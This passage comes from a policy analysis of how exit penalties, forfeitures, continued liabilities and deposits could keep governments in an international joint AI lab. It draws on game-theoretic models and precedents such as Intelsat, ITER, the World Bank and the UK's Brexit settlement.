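If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, defection is worthwhile for a bloc only if its chance of winning is above 74%. Quick detection keeps that chance closer to 50%, because the other bloc can respond before the defector builds a lead.

The same formula shows how a joint lab can become unstable as it advances. A member with a 60% chance of winning expects 0.81 from defecting, less than the 1 it expects from cooperating, so it stays. At 80% it expects 1.08 from defecting, so it needs to face an expected penalty of 0.08 to stay. If winning is also worth 2 instead of 1.5, the expected penalty needs to be 0.44, nearly half the value of cooperation.

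The study treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, which it acknowledges makes defection look less attractive than it is. If defeat is worth 0.3, the threshold falls from 74% to 68%. The study also contains an error with the opposite effect. It states that cooperation is stable, whatever the defector's chance of winning, if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 ÷ the value of winning. The correct bound is 1 − (1 ÷ the value of winning). When winning is worth 1.5, the chance of catastrophe needs to exceed only one in three, not two in three.

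The chance of catastrophe may also fall as the lab learns to control its systems, and a member that leaves can take those lessons with it. For a member with a 75% chance of winning a prize worth 1.5, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 5% raises the value of defecting from 0.79 to 1.07. Successful safety research could therefore make leaving more tempting. Gan finds the opposite, that matched safety research extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5, but assumes that the benefits of this research stop when a country defects. That assumption is plausible for safety tools that run only on the lab's machines, but less so for what researchers remember.

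Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. If the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of a system that can overpower armies would be disastrous. Even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects its rivals to.

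In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that the other will too. A lab whose members faced these payoffs would hardly need exit penalties. Cooperation wouldn't have to unravel from the last round either, because a state would still do better by holding back in that round if it expected the other to do the same.

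This depends heavily on a state gaining little by racing alone. If the payoff from racing alone is 9 instead of 2, a state has to be at least 50% confident that the other will hold back. If the payoff is above 10, racing is better whatever the other state does. A lab's progress could raise this payoff by making the technology look achievable and controllable. Roussel and colleagues find that a trust dilemma is only one of four possible outcomes in their model. When rivals are nearly level and don't fear a loss of control enough, a race is the only stable result. Certainty that superintelligence is feasible also encourages racing, and a successful lab would make states more certain that it is.

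Katzke and Futerman describe a government that would build its own system despite seeing a 10% chance of losing control of it, because it sees a 20% chance that a rival will otherwise build one. They also doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. If they are right, exit penalties can't stop a government from leaving if it believes its survival depends on it, and they aren't needed for a government that thinks racing is suicidal. Penalties can still influence governments between these extremes, where most members would probably be for most of the lab's life.

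Fear of a race can also weaken the threat of punishment. When Gan increases the assumed chance that a race ends in catastrophe to 80%, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret program. Its threat to respond becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

### Keeping the penalty ahead of the temptation

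One remedy is to tie the penalty to capability milestones instead of dates. In the schedule above, the expected penalty could rise to 130 once the lab's systems can do an agreed share of its research. That would outweigh the temptation to leave until about month 25, and if progress sped up, the penalty would rise sooner too. But the lab has to reach the milestone before month 16, when the original penalty stops being enough. A member that sees an increase coming may also leave just before it, so the existing penalty has to be enough until each milestone is reached.

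Members can also manipulate milestones. In discussing when to relax limits on AI, Finke notes that accurate conditions are generally harder to verify and that interested parties will work to satisfy or block them. A member planning to leave would want the lab's tests to show slow progress. The computing power used in a training run is easier to check, but it doesn't reflect improvements in data and algorithms.

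A stake that rises in value with the lab avoids the need for tests. If a member would forfeit shares worth 50 at signing and their value doubles every year, it would lose 200 by leaving in year 2, compared with a temptation of 120. But a member that expects to beat the lab also expects the lab's shares to lose value, so the penalty looks smallest to the member most confident of winning. Assets unrelated to the lab avoid this problem, but their value doesn't grow with the lab's.

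The lab could also require fresh commitments before each large training run and exclude any member that refuses. Making the runs smaller, with a renewal before each, would help keep any single shift in power smaller than what members gain by staying together. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes something similar for chips, whose operating rules would expire after perhaps three months unless the major states all signed an update. During a disagreement, a majority could extend the old rules so that no single state could hold the system hostage. A lab could likewise let a majority continue existing work but require new commitments from everyone for a larger run.

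A member tempted to leave can bargain at each renewal, and its position is strongest just before a training run that the others badly want. Fixing the formula for new commitments at signing would limit this bargaining power. The last run is the hardest case because no renewal follows it, so its commitments have to cover all the remaining temptation to leave.

All three remedies require governments to accept much larger future penalties when they sign. The expected penalty must be 240, eight times the temptation at signing, to cover the temptation in year 3, and a cautious government may refuse. Founders can reduce the penalty needed by limiting what a departing member could finish alone. In the earlier example, if the member's chance of finishing first rose to 15% instead of 30%, its temptation would be 30 instead of 120, and the original penalty of 50 would still be enough.

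## Forfeiting contributions and settling a leaver's debts

Forfeiture is the simplest exit penalty because the lab already has what the departing member paid in, so nobody needs to collect it. But money the lab has spent is gone whether the member stays or leaves, so past payments alone give a member no reason to stay.

Suppose that staying is worth 100 to a hypothetical member and leaving is worth 130. If the treaty refunded 25 of its contributions on departure, leaving would be worth 155. Forfeiture removes that refund, but the member would still gain 30 by leaving.

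Drafters can also add continued liability, under which the leaver keeps paying its share of costs the members agreed to together, and an exit charge, which is a further sum it owes for leaving. Suppose the 130 includes 15 that the member saves by no longer paying for a facility under construction, and the lab has a 60% chance of collecting a charge.

| Exit terms | Value of leaving | Temptation to leave |
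|---|---|---|
| Refund of 25 | 155 | 55 |
| Forfeiture | 130 | 30 |
| Forfeiture and continued liability of 15 | 115 | 15 |
| The same, plus a charge of 25 | 100 | 0 |

The table assumes that the leaver pays its continuing share in full. If the leaver can expect to pay only 60% of that share, the temptation in the third row is 21 and the charge has to be 35.

The timing of contributions matters more than their total. Suppose the member's 100 from staying consists of future benefits worth 140 minus 40 in contributions still due. If it had paid the 40 at the start, staying would now be worth 140, which is more than it could get by leaving. Early payment therefore helps to keep members in the lab, because they have already paid for benefits they haven't yet received. But it requires governments to trust the lab with more money before they have seen any results, and it stops working once members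 have received most of the benefits.

### What a leaver gets back

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought uses as its model, bought out departing members instead of keeping their capital. Under its 1971 Operating Agreement, it took the original cost of its assets, subtracted depreciation and debts, and multiplied the result by the leaver's investment share. If the assets had cost 1,000, with depreciation of 300 and debts of 200, a member with a 10% share would receive 50. Intelsat also adjusted for any shortfall or excess in the returns it had paid on members' capital.

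The leaver could wait years for this money, because Intelsat normally paid it over the same period in which the remaining members recovered their own capital. The unpaid balance earned interest at a rate set by Intelsat's board. Intelsat used its revenue first to cover running costs and repay the other members' capital, then to pay the leaver, and then to pay the other members their returns.

The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* also provide for a buyout at book value. A member can leave by written notice, which takes effect the day it arrives. The Bank waits at least six months before paying, and withholds enough to cover what the government, its central bank and its agencies owe as borrowers or guarantors. If a leaver's shares are worth 50 and it owes 35, it can receive 15 after six months and the rest as it clears its debts. The Bank may also use the withheld money to pay those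 debts as they fall due.

Two other provisions prevent a member from avoiding foreseeable losses by leaving. If loans from before the exit later go bad and the losses exceed the Bank's reserves, the former member must repay the amount by which its buyout would have been smaller had those losses been counted. If the Bank permanently stops lending within six months of the exit, the rules for winding it up also apply to the former member.

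A joint lab could usefully copy the holdback. The lab would enforce it by withholding money from the leaver's refund, which is far easier than suing a government. For any debt up to the size of the refund, q would therefore be close to 1.

Intelsat's treatment of members that breached their obligations is a worse model. Under Article XVI of its main agreement, reproduced by the Japanese space agency JAXA, the member states could decide that a government in breach was "deemed to have withdrawn". That government then received the same settlement as one that had left by giving notice. In a joint AI lab with those terms, a member caught running a secret rival program would receive cash that it could use to finance that program.

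### What a leaver still owes

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has stricter terms. Its 2006 agreement (available on EUR-Lex) barred any withdrawal for the first ten years and never allows the host to leave. Other members can now give notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year. A member that leaves still owes its contribution to construction. If it leaves once the reactor is operating, it also owes its agreed share of decommissioning.

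ITER puts Europe's share of construction costs at 45.6% and each of the other six members' shares at 9.1%. A member that leaves during construction still owes its full share, which is its largest immediate bill, but avoids the costs of operation and decommissioning. Leaving is therefore cheapest just before the reactor starts work. A similar clause in an AI lab's agreement could encourage members to leave shortly before a new system comes into use, when the other members might least want to lose them.

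ITER's terms on knowledge are much more generous. Members must license the inventions they make for the project to one another, and for publicly funded fusion research those licences are free and irrevocable. Withdrawal doesn't affect existing rights, so a former member could argue that it may keep using everything it had already received. That suits a project whose members want fusion research to spread, but in a joint AI lab the same terms would give leavers a legal right to the know-how that makes leaving attractive.

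A member leaving Intelsat had a narrower continuing liability than one leaving ITER. It had to fund its share of contracts that Intelsat had specifically authorised before receiving its notice, and of liabilities from earlier acts. Intelsat's board could waive either obligation. The leaver lost its votes as soon as it gave notice, so it couldn't vote for spending that the others would have to cover. Intelsat repaid these contributions over time, so they were more like a forced investment than a fine.

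ITER's rule requires a defined facility with an agreed cost. Intelsat's rule is easier to apply to a frontier lab, which never finishes building because each training run leads to a larger one. But Intelsat's rule lets a member give notice the day before a vote on a large expense. If a 10% member left just before the lab approved a run costing $6.6 billion, the cost that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, it would avoid paying $660 million. Members could instead approve budgets for two or three years at a time and remain liable for their share of the whole budget even if they leave. A shorter budget period would make joining less risky for a cautious government.

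EU law leaves most of these choices to the founders of EFAI. The 2022 decision on digital infrastructure consortia, also on EUR-Lex, has no withdrawal clause. It requires a consortium's statutes to include a procedure for changing membership, a duty to contribute to the budget, and, where relevant, rules on who owns infrastructure and intellectual property. A member is liable for the consortium's debts only up to what it has contributed, unless the statutes set a higher fixed amount or make liability unlimited. The founders should decide this early, because any later change to the liability rules has to go through the European Commission's approval procedure.

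The decision also permits a partial exit. Only states that contribute money or other resources can be voting members, but EU states that contribute nothing may join as observers. Unless the statutes prevent it, a member could stop contributing and return as an observer. It would lose its vote but could still follow the work.

EFAI would have an advantage over ITER, whose members go to arbitration only if they agree to it when a dispute arises. The Court of Justice hears disputes in an EU consortium where it has jurisdiction, and the law of the state where the consortium has its seat determines which court hears the rest. But there may be little capital to dispute, because the non-profit lab would belong to the consortium. A departing state would probably have no lab shares of its own and no future dividends to lose.

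### Three attempts to leave or cut back

At least one member left Intelsat on the schedule set by its withdrawal clause. United Nations treaty records show that the Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice on 10 September 1976 and ceased to be a member exactly three months later. The case is weak evidence about whether the clause deterred members from leaving, because Taiwan was losing its place in international organisations generally and probably didn't leave to build something better.

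Iran's departure from Eurodif, a French-led uranium enrichment company, was much less orderly. Iran had joined in 1975 with an indirect stake of 10%. It lent $1 billion towards the plant, and another $180 million in 1977, in return for the right to buy 10% of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled its orders and stopped paying. Eurodif claimed compensation and asked French courts to freeze the loan repayments. In 1984 France's highest civil court held that state immunity did not always protect assets tied to the commercial dealings in dispute.

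France nevertheless made a first loan repayment of $330 million in November 1986, while groups allied with Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon. A settlement in December 1991 brought the total to about $1.6 billion, including interest. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but received no enriched uranium.

Iran recovered its capital after twelve years but never got the product it had joined for. The freeze held for several years because the debtor was in France, and it ended when Iran had leverage elsewhere. Founders of a lab should expect the same with any large forfeited sum, because a former member can keep demanding it for decades. A harsher clause would not have kept Iran in, because no government weighs exit terms before a revolution.

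Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed in December 1997 to buy 620 Eurofighter combat aircraft, including 232 for Britain and 180 for Germany. A partner that cut its order would have to compensate the others for the extra costs. By most accounts Britain pressed hardest for this term, because Germany's defence minister had tried to abandon the project in 1992. By the mid-2000s Britain wanted fewer aircraft itself and was bound by the same term.

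The partners had planned a final batch of 236 aircraft. In 2009 they ordered 112 of them for about €9 billion, and Britain took 40. Saudi Arabia received 24 aircraft from Britain's earlier orders, and Britain ended up buying 160 for itself.

The terms seem to have made Britain buy more than it wanted, which suggests that a charge can influence allies that expect to keep working together. But the partners never ordered the other 124 aircraft in the batch. A duty to compensate the others has little force when everyone wants to cut back at once, as might happen in a lab that has fallen far behind private companies.

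### Letting a leaver sell its stake

A lab could also let members sell their shares. In the Open Global Investment model, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, private companies develop AGI under their host government's regulation, and investors around the world, including other governments, can buy shares in them. A government that wants to leave can sell its shares at the market price, so it doesn't have to negotiate a settlement and the other shareholders don't have to fund a buyout.

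Saleable shares make joining safer, since a government forced to leave can recover much of its money, but they also remove most of the deterrent to leaving. The member in the earlier example has a 10% share of a system worth 600 and a 30% chance of finishing first alone. If it forfeits its shares when it leaves, it gains 120. If it keeps them, its gain rises to 162, because they are still worth 60 whenever the lab wins, which happens 70% of the time. If it sells them for 60 before anyone learns of its plans, it gains 180, and the buyers lose 18 because the shares are worth only 42 once the rival program is known.

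A compromise would let a withdrawing member sell its shares, but only after public notice and only to the other members or to buyers they approve. A member that started a rival program would forfeit its shares. Under Forethought's plan, the states and companies that join later are likely buyers. The members would still need a formula for when nobody bids.

### Putting a value on an unfinished lab

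Book value, which both Intelsat and the World Bank use, could differ widely from what a member's stake in an AI lab is worth. Suppose a lab has spent 600 on machines and 400 on research and training runs. After two years it has written the machines down by half, and its accounts treat the research as an expense. Its book value is 300, so a member that paid in 100 for a 10% share would get 30 back. If investors think the lab is worth 5,000, that member gives up a stake worth 500. If the research has failed and the whole lab would sell for 200, the member's stake is worth only 20, and the clause pays it 10 more than that for leaving.

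Paying the lower of book value and an independent valuation would remove the premium. The treaty should also specify how to account for training runs. If the lab in the example recorded its 400 of research as an asset and also wrote it down by half, the leaver's refund would rise from 30 to 50 without any change in what the lab could do.

Contributions in kind need a price from the start. Nine-tenths of ITER's contributions arrive as finished components, systems or buildings. According to the European Commission, the parties settled matters including value estimates, the form of contributions and cost sharing in separate documents. EFAI's founders have yet to settle such matters for computing time. According to Libnanews, their launch document doesn't specify how the 100 million hours a year would be divided among the states or which sites would supply them.

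Suppose one state promises 20 million computing hours a year for five years and leaves after two. It still owes 60 million hours, worth €120 million at a hypothetical price of €2 an hour. If newer chips halve the price, the value of the debt halves too. And if the treaty counts hours without setting a performance standard, the leaver could settle the debt with hours on old machines that nobody wants. A cash value fixed at signing avoids both problems. The lab also needs the right to keep using machines on the leaver's territory until it has moved its work elsewhere.

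The lab should pay any refund in instalments and have the right to stop if the former member begins unauthorised training. The unpaid part then works much like a deposit, but the member doesn't have to put up extra money in advance.

### Signs that the clause has stopped working

Payment records may give early warning that a member is preparing to leave. A member that starts lending equipment instead of transferring ownership, or refuses to commit funds beyond the current year, is reducing what it could forfeit.

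Intelsat's rules also let a member leave gradually. Intelsat recalculated investment shares every year in proportion to use and paid members for any reduction. A member could therefore recover most of its capital by using Intelsat less, and shrink its share to as little as 0.05% without giving notice. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones such as Eutelsat in the 1980s. Many of the governments behind those systems were still Intelsat members. If a lab ties capital to use in the same way, it should find out why a member's use is falling before it pays for the reduction.

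## What the United Kingdom paid on leaving the European Union

The United Kingdom's settlement with the European Union is the best-documented exit bill between states. Britain voted to leave in June 2016, gave notice in March 2017 and left on 31 January 2020. It still followed EU rules and paid into the EU budget for the next eleven months. Some payments under the settlement will continue until about 2065.

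Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union let a member withdraw but didn't mention money, so the UK and the EU had to negotiate the financial terms during the exit. The founders of a joint AI lab could agree on such terms when they sign the founding agreement.

### How the two sides calculated the bill

The size of the bill was uncertain at first. In March 2017 the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Brexit and the EU budget* (2017) put the possible EU claim at about €15 billion to more than €60 billion, depending on which debts counted and what share of them fell to Britain. For EU staff pensions, Britain would owe about €2.5 billion if its share were 4%, in line with the number of British staff, or about €9.6 billion if its share were 15%, in line with gross budget contributions.

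In December 2017 the two sides agreed on a method but not on a total. The Treasury published its first estimate a month later, and the National Audit Office's *Exiting the EU* (2018) breaks it down:

| Part of the bill | First estimate | When most payments fall due |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to the 2019 and 2020 budgets | €17–18 billion | 2019–2020 |
| Share of spending committed but not yet paid at the end of 2020 | €21–23 billion | 2021–2026 |
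| Share of pensions and other liabilities, less assets | €2–4 billion | 2021–2064 |
| Total | €40–45 billion (£35–39 billion) | |

The budget contributions arose because the EU plans its spending in seven-year periods, and Britain expected to leave in March 2019, 21 months before the current period ended. The British government promised that no other member would have to pay more or receive less during that period because Britain had left.

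The unpaid commitments arise because the EU can sign a grant in one year and pay it out over several more, so each budget period ends with a large balance still to pay. Britain's share of that balance, and of the pensions and other liabilities, equals its share of all members' budget contributions from 2014 to 2020, after its rebate. The Treasury estimated this share at 12.7%. If the EU still owed €100 million on a research programme at the end of 2020, Britain would pay €12.7 million of it, but only when the programme's bills arrived.

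The estimate also subtracted what British recipients, such as universities and farmers, would get from EU programmes. The Treasury expected them to receive €13.5 billion up to the end of 2020 and €11.3 billion afterwards.

Britain would have paid all three parts of the settlement if it had stayed, so the settlement was a continued liability rather than a charge for leaving. A member that leaves ITER similarly still owes its share of construction costs.

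### The sums so far

The latest official figure, from HM Treasury's *The European Union Finances Statement 2025* (2026), is £30.9 billion. Britain had paid £25.7 billion of this by the end of 2025 and expected to pay about £5.3 billion more. The total is lower than the first estimate because Britain left ten months later than planned and paid a net £6.9 billion during those months as an ordinary member. With that money included, the total is £37.9 billion, which is within the range of the first estimate.

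The estimate varied in the meantime. In July 2022 it rose to £42.5 billion, largely because the pensions were revalued, according to The Brussels Times' *Brexit 'divorce bill'*. Pension payments stretch over decades, so their value today depends heavily on the discount rate, the annual percentage by which accountants mark down future payments. If pensions were not discounted, the current total would be £11.2 billion higher. A lab that promises its staff pensions should choose the method for setting the discount rate before any member leaves.

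The EU invoices Britain twice a year, and Britain pays in euros in monthly instalments. In 2025 it owed €1,963 million for old commitments and €334 million for pensions. Credits, including €431 million from fines the EU had collected, reduced the net payment to €1,537 million.

A former member has no vote on decisions that affect what it owes. The National Audit Office warned that the cut-off date of 31 December 2020 could influence when the EU recognised a liability or sold an asset. The agreement limits this risk by making Britain pay only for liabilities that fall due, shielding it from later increases in the EU's spending limits, and letting it inspect the information behind the invoices. Even so, in March 2026 the two sides were still discussing one budget item for which the European Commission considers Britain liable.

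### Capital in the European Investment Bank

Britain also owned part of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending institution. The bank is returning Britain's €3.5 billion of paid-in capital in 12 annual instalments. HM Treasury received the sixth, of €300 million, in 2025. Britain gets no interest and no share of the bank's accumulated profits. At an interest rate of 3%, the 12 instalments were worth only about €3.0 billion when the first was paid.

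These terms are harsher than Intelsat's, which included interest. The House of Lords European Union Committee noted that Britain had also contributed to the bank's reserves when it joined. Britain also remains exposed to losses on the bank's older operations through a guarantee that started at €35.7 billion and shrinks as borrowers repay.

The profits are the part of the settlement that most resembles a forfeiture. Britain had little legal basis for demanding more, because the EU is a legal person and owns its property. The committee concluded that a departing state could claim a share of EU assets only if a withdrawal agreement gave it one. The same would probably apply to a joint lab with its own legal personality, so a member that expects a refund should insist on a clause providing for one.

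### Whether Britain had to pay

The committee also concluded that Britain would have no enforceable duty to pay anything if it left without a deal. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention normally preserves a leaver's existing debts. The committee argued that Article 50 overrides it, because under Article 50 the EU treaties "shall cease to apply" two years after notice if there is no agreement or extension. The budget rules depend on those treaties and would lapse with them. The EU's Court of Justice would lose its jurisdiction over Britain, and EU law bars member states from taking disputes about the treaties to any other court.

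Other lawyers disagreed. Waibel, in *The UK’s Liability for Financial Obligations Arising out of Its EU Membership*, argues that Article 50 replaces only the default procedure for leaving, such as the length of notice. Because the article doesn't mention debts, the general rule still applies to them, and Britain would still owe its share. Waibel adds that the Court of Justice could have ruled on the debt before Britain left, and arguably could have heard a case afterwards about earlier obligations. A commentary from the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, points out that the two-year limit exists to stop a state from being trapped in the EU and has nothing to do with that state's debts.

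The barrister Pavlos Eleftheriadis objected that the committee had rejected the opinion of two of its three expert witnesses, Takis Tridimas and Rhodri Thompson. They thought that leaving might fix Britain's debts in place rather than cancel them, but conceded that it was hard to see where the EU could enforce them.

The committee's critics seem to have the better argument about whether Britain owed the money, but the committee had stronger grounds for doubting that anyone could collect it. No court decided the matter because the two sides reached an agreement. A lab's treaty would prevent most of such a dispute with two sentences, one stating that a member still owes its share of approved spending after it withdraws and another naming the tribunal that hears claims against former members.

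### Why Britain paid

The order of the negotiations gave Britain a strong reason to pay. Talks on its future relationship with the EU could begin only after "sufficient progress" on money, the rights of citizens living abroad, and the Irish border. Formal talks opened in June 2017. In September the prime minister, Theresa May, promised to honour the commitments Britain had made as a member, and in December the two sides agreed on a method for calculating the payment. The European Commission then recommended moving on to the next phase.

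Britain badly wanted that next phase because the EU was its largest trading partner. The House of Lords European Union Committee had found that no payment was enforceable, but it had also warned that the other members might well demand money in return for a preferential trading relationship or a transitional arrangement. Britain also got an immediate benefit from its payments, since it could take part in EU programmes until the end of 2020.

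The order of the negotiations also favoured the EU in a second way. Both sides had said that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, but this covered only the withdrawal agreement, not a trade deal. The National Audit Office pointed out in November 2018 that ratifying the withdrawal agreement would commit Britain to paying before the future relationship was final. Ratification would also turn a disputed claim into an explicit treaty debt.

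Trade may not be the only reason the United Kingdom paid. The government said repeatedly that it would meet its obligations, and it had reason to look reliable because it was about to negotiate trade deals around the world. All these motives favoured paying, so the case can't show how much each one mattered. But other states have left international organisations without paying what they owed, so a lab shouldn't rely on reputation alone to make departing members pay.

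### Whether the bill deterred anyone

Britain left despite the bill, but this is weak evidence on whether exit penalties deter members from leaving. Britain voted before any figure had been agreed, and press reports of a €20 billion or €60 billion demand appeared only in the autumn after the referendum. The bill also did little more than cancel what Britain would have saved by escaping shared costs. In the earlier example, a member gains 30 by leaving, 15 of which comes from escaping shared costs. A settlement like Britain's would remove that 15 and leave the member with a gain of 15. Britain's exclusion from the secure service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, was closer to a real exit penalty.

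Britain's troubles seem to have made leaving slightly less attractive in other EU countries. In *The reverberations of British Brexit politics abroad*, Malet and Walter (2023) used a survey that happened to be under way in 14 of those countries when Theresa May postponed a parliamentary vote on her withdrawal deal in December 2018 and when Parliament rejected the deal in January 2019. They compared people interviewed in the 15 days before each event with people interviewed in the 15 days after.

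Support for European integration rose by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after both the postponement and the rejection. The share who would vote to stay in the EU rose from 75.2% to 78.0% after the postponement and from 70.1% to 75.5% after the rejection, though the second increase wasn't statistically significant in the fuller model. After the postponement, the gain came from people who had been undecided or would have abstained, and support for leaving hardly changed. The effect on support for integration was stronger when measured one week either side of the events and weaker over three or four weeks, so it may not have lasted.

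A separate survey that followed the same Germans from November 2018 to mid-2019 found that support for integration rose by about four points on a 100-point scale. Support barely changed among people who still thought Brexit was good at the end of that period.

Boris Johnson's victory in the December 2019 election, on a promise to complete Brexit, made people in the other 27 EU countries about two percentage points less likely to say that the EU was heading in the right direction. This fits the argument in *Brexit domino* (Walter 2020) that a smooth exit encourages support for leaving in other countries and a painful one discourages it. Malet and Walter cite a 2019 experiment that found only the encouraging effect.

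None of these results measures a reaction to the bill. People abroad were watching a government lose votes and a prime minister lose authority, and the money was a small part of what they saw. The studies are also about voters, whereas ministers and officials who follow the details would probably decide whether to leave a lab. They would pay most attention to how the leaver's own AI program was doing. If it soon trained a competitive model, other members would have a much stronger reason to leave too than any election result would give them.

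### What a lab could copy

The formula is the easiest part to copy. A lab could charge a leaver for part of the spending that members had approved before it gave notice but had not yet paid, based on its average share of contributions over the current budget period. If the lab had approved €4 billion and paid €1 billion of it, a member with a 12% share would owe €360 million as the bills arrived. If the lab then cancelled a project, the leaver's share of the savings would come off its debt. A known formula also makes joining less risky, because a government can work out its largest possible bill before it signs.

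Instalments make a large debt easier to accept, but a departing member could stop paying once it has what it wants. A holdback like the World Bank's would reduce this risk if the lab repaid the member's capital on the same schedule as the instalments.

A lab could also hold its exit talks in sequence, and discuss a departing member's future access to models only after agreeing on that member's debts and the return of any model weights. But it would have to move faster than the European Union did. Britain's exit took 34 months from notice to departure, and Britain remained a member throughout. If the temptation to leave doubles every year, it would grow about sevenfold in that time, and the departing member would still be learning from the lab. The lab would need to close new research to a departing member on the day that member gave notice.

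A joint lab would find it hardest to reproduce the trade relationship that made settlement worthwhile for Britain. If a leaver owes €360 million and continued access to the lab's models is worth only €200 million to it, withholding that access won't make it pay. EFAI is better placed than most, because a state that left the lab would still be in the EU with the other members. Under Forethought's plan, a country could lose AI-related trade for unauthorised training, but not for unpaid debts. If the United States left that project, it would, unlike Britain, be the larger economy, and the remaining members would have more to lose from a breakdown in trade.

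## Deposits that a member loses if it leaves

Britain kept paying the European Union partly because it still wanted a trade deal, and a lab may have nothing comparable to offer a former member. A deposit removes the need for such an incentive, because each member hands over the asset in advance and nobody has to collect money from a government that has already left. A deposit also stays unspent, unlike a contribution to the lab's budget, so the member can still lose it years later.

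### How a pledge makes a promise believable

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* retells an extreme example that the economist Thomas Schelling gave in 1960. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would promise silence, but has no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper can expose him if he goes to the police.

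Oliver Williamson's 1983 article on hostages in trade applied this idea to business, where one side often has to invest before it knows whether the other will stay. The survey's main example is an employer that trains a worker who may then take a better offer elsewhere. The worker could sign a contract to repay part of the training costs if they quit early, or buy a house near the job. A joint AI lab is in the same position as the employer because it trains members' staff before it knows which members will stay.

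A worker can pledge to stay by buying a house near the job or by agreeing to repay the employer after quitting. Both pledges make quitting more expensive, but only the repayment compensates the employer. Buying a house may also signal that the worker expects to stay, because a worker who expected an offer from another city would be less likely to buy one. In the survey's model, a pledge works as a signal only if it is less of a burden for reliable partners than for unreliable ones. Cash would therefore be a weak signal in a lab, since tying up a billion euros costs a loyal government about as much as a disloyal one. A government could send a better signal by placing its best chips abroad, because that is a much greater sacrifice for a government planning its own frontier program.

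A refusal to pledge is harder to interpret. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* cites anecdotal evidence that the states most sceptical of enforcing the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, were those that doubted they would comply. But some states object on principle. In Amundsen, Lie and colleagues' *Effective climate agreement not likely* (2014), the political scientist Jon Hovi gives the example of China, which opposes international intervention in domestic affairs.

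The holder of a pledge may also be tempted to keep it, a danger Williamson called the "expropriation hazard". In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman imagines a buyer who orders rice for delivery in a month. If the buyer pays a deposit, the seller has more reason to break the deal, keep the money and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer leaves a son with the seller instead, the seller gains nothing by keeping him. A pledge is therefore safest when it is valuable to the giver but useless to the holder.

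Pledges can also fail because the holder overestimates how much the giver values them. In Friedman's account of a twelfth-century English civil war, John Marshal promised to surrender a castle to King Stephen unless help came within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. John used the truce to bring in troops and supplies, then told Stephen that he could have more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill the boy. A lab could keep a cash deposit without qualms, but it could easily overestimate the pledge, as Stephen did, and accept a deposit that a rich member is willing to lose.

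### A deposit scheme step by step

Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, designed a deposit scheme for groups with no authority above them, such as the parties to a climate treaty. It has two stages:

1. Every member decides whether to pay a deposit into a neutral fund.
2. If they all pay, each member then decides whether to make its agreed contribution. The fund returns the deposits of those that contribute and keeps the rest. If anyone declined to pay in the first stage, the fund returns every deposit and the members contribute only if they want to.

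Suppose five members each agree to contribute 10, and each contribution gives every member, including the contributor, a benefit of 4. If all five contribute, each receives 20 and pays 10, for a gain of 10. A member that holds back while the others contribute receives 16 and pays nothing, so it gains 6 more than if it had contributed. But if all five hold back for this reason, none of them gains anything.

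The deposit has to outweigh that advantage of 6. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, an earlier version of the work, give the general condition:

deposit > (cost per unit contributed − own benefit per unit) × agreed contribution

Here the threshold is (1 − 0.4) × 10, or 6. At exactly 6, a member would be indifferent between contributing and holding back, so the deposit should be slightly larger. With a deposit of 7, a member that holds back ends up with 16 − 7 = 9, less than the 10 it would get by contributing. Holding back leaves it worse off whatever the other members do.

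Paying the deposit is also safe. If another member has refused to pay, the fund returns the money. If all the others have paid, the last member gains 10 by paying and nothing by refusing. But the scheme can still fail if two members each expect the other to refuse, because neither can make it succeed by paying alone. A small fee for running the fund makes this problem slightly worse, because a member that pays while others refuse loses the fee. Gerber and Wichardt show that with such a fee exactly two outcomes are stable: everybody pays, or nobody does.

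Members also need enough money for the deposit and the contribution together, which is at least 16 in the example. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large contribution into steps and returning the deposit after each one. With five steps of 2, each step needs a deposit of only 1.2, so a member would need 11.2 in total.

This works well for contributions, but an exit penalty in a joint lab has a different purpose, because a member might pay everything it owes, recover its deposit, and leave with what its staff have learned. The lab would have to hold the deposit for as long as that knowledge was dangerous, even after an open withdrawal. It could keep part of the deposit when a member withdraws and return the rest after, say, two years without a rival program.

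Gerber and Wichardt would let the fund require members to prove that they had contributed, so the fund would avoid most of the work of investigating. This suits deliveries of money or chips, which a government can easily prove. But the lab would still need inspectors to detect defection, because a government can't easily prove that it has no secret training run.

### Imperfect monitoring and states that stay out

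*Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2013) considers how imperfect monitoring and partial participation affect such schemes. The five-member example shows why both matter.

If the fund discovers only 60% of breaches, the minimum deposit rises from 6 to 10. If it also wrongly finds 10% of honest members in breach, cheating raises a member's chance of losing its deposit by only 50 percentage points, so the minimum rises to 12. An honest member would then lose, on average, 1.2 of its gain of 10 to these errors.

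The survey on hostages similarly finds that, in its model, the value of a pledge has a limit only if the giver might lose it without cheating, for example because a worker falls ill. A lab member might likewise miss a delivery of computing time because its chip supplier is late. Under the two-stage scheme, it would lose its whole deposit even if it had delivered 99% of what it owed.

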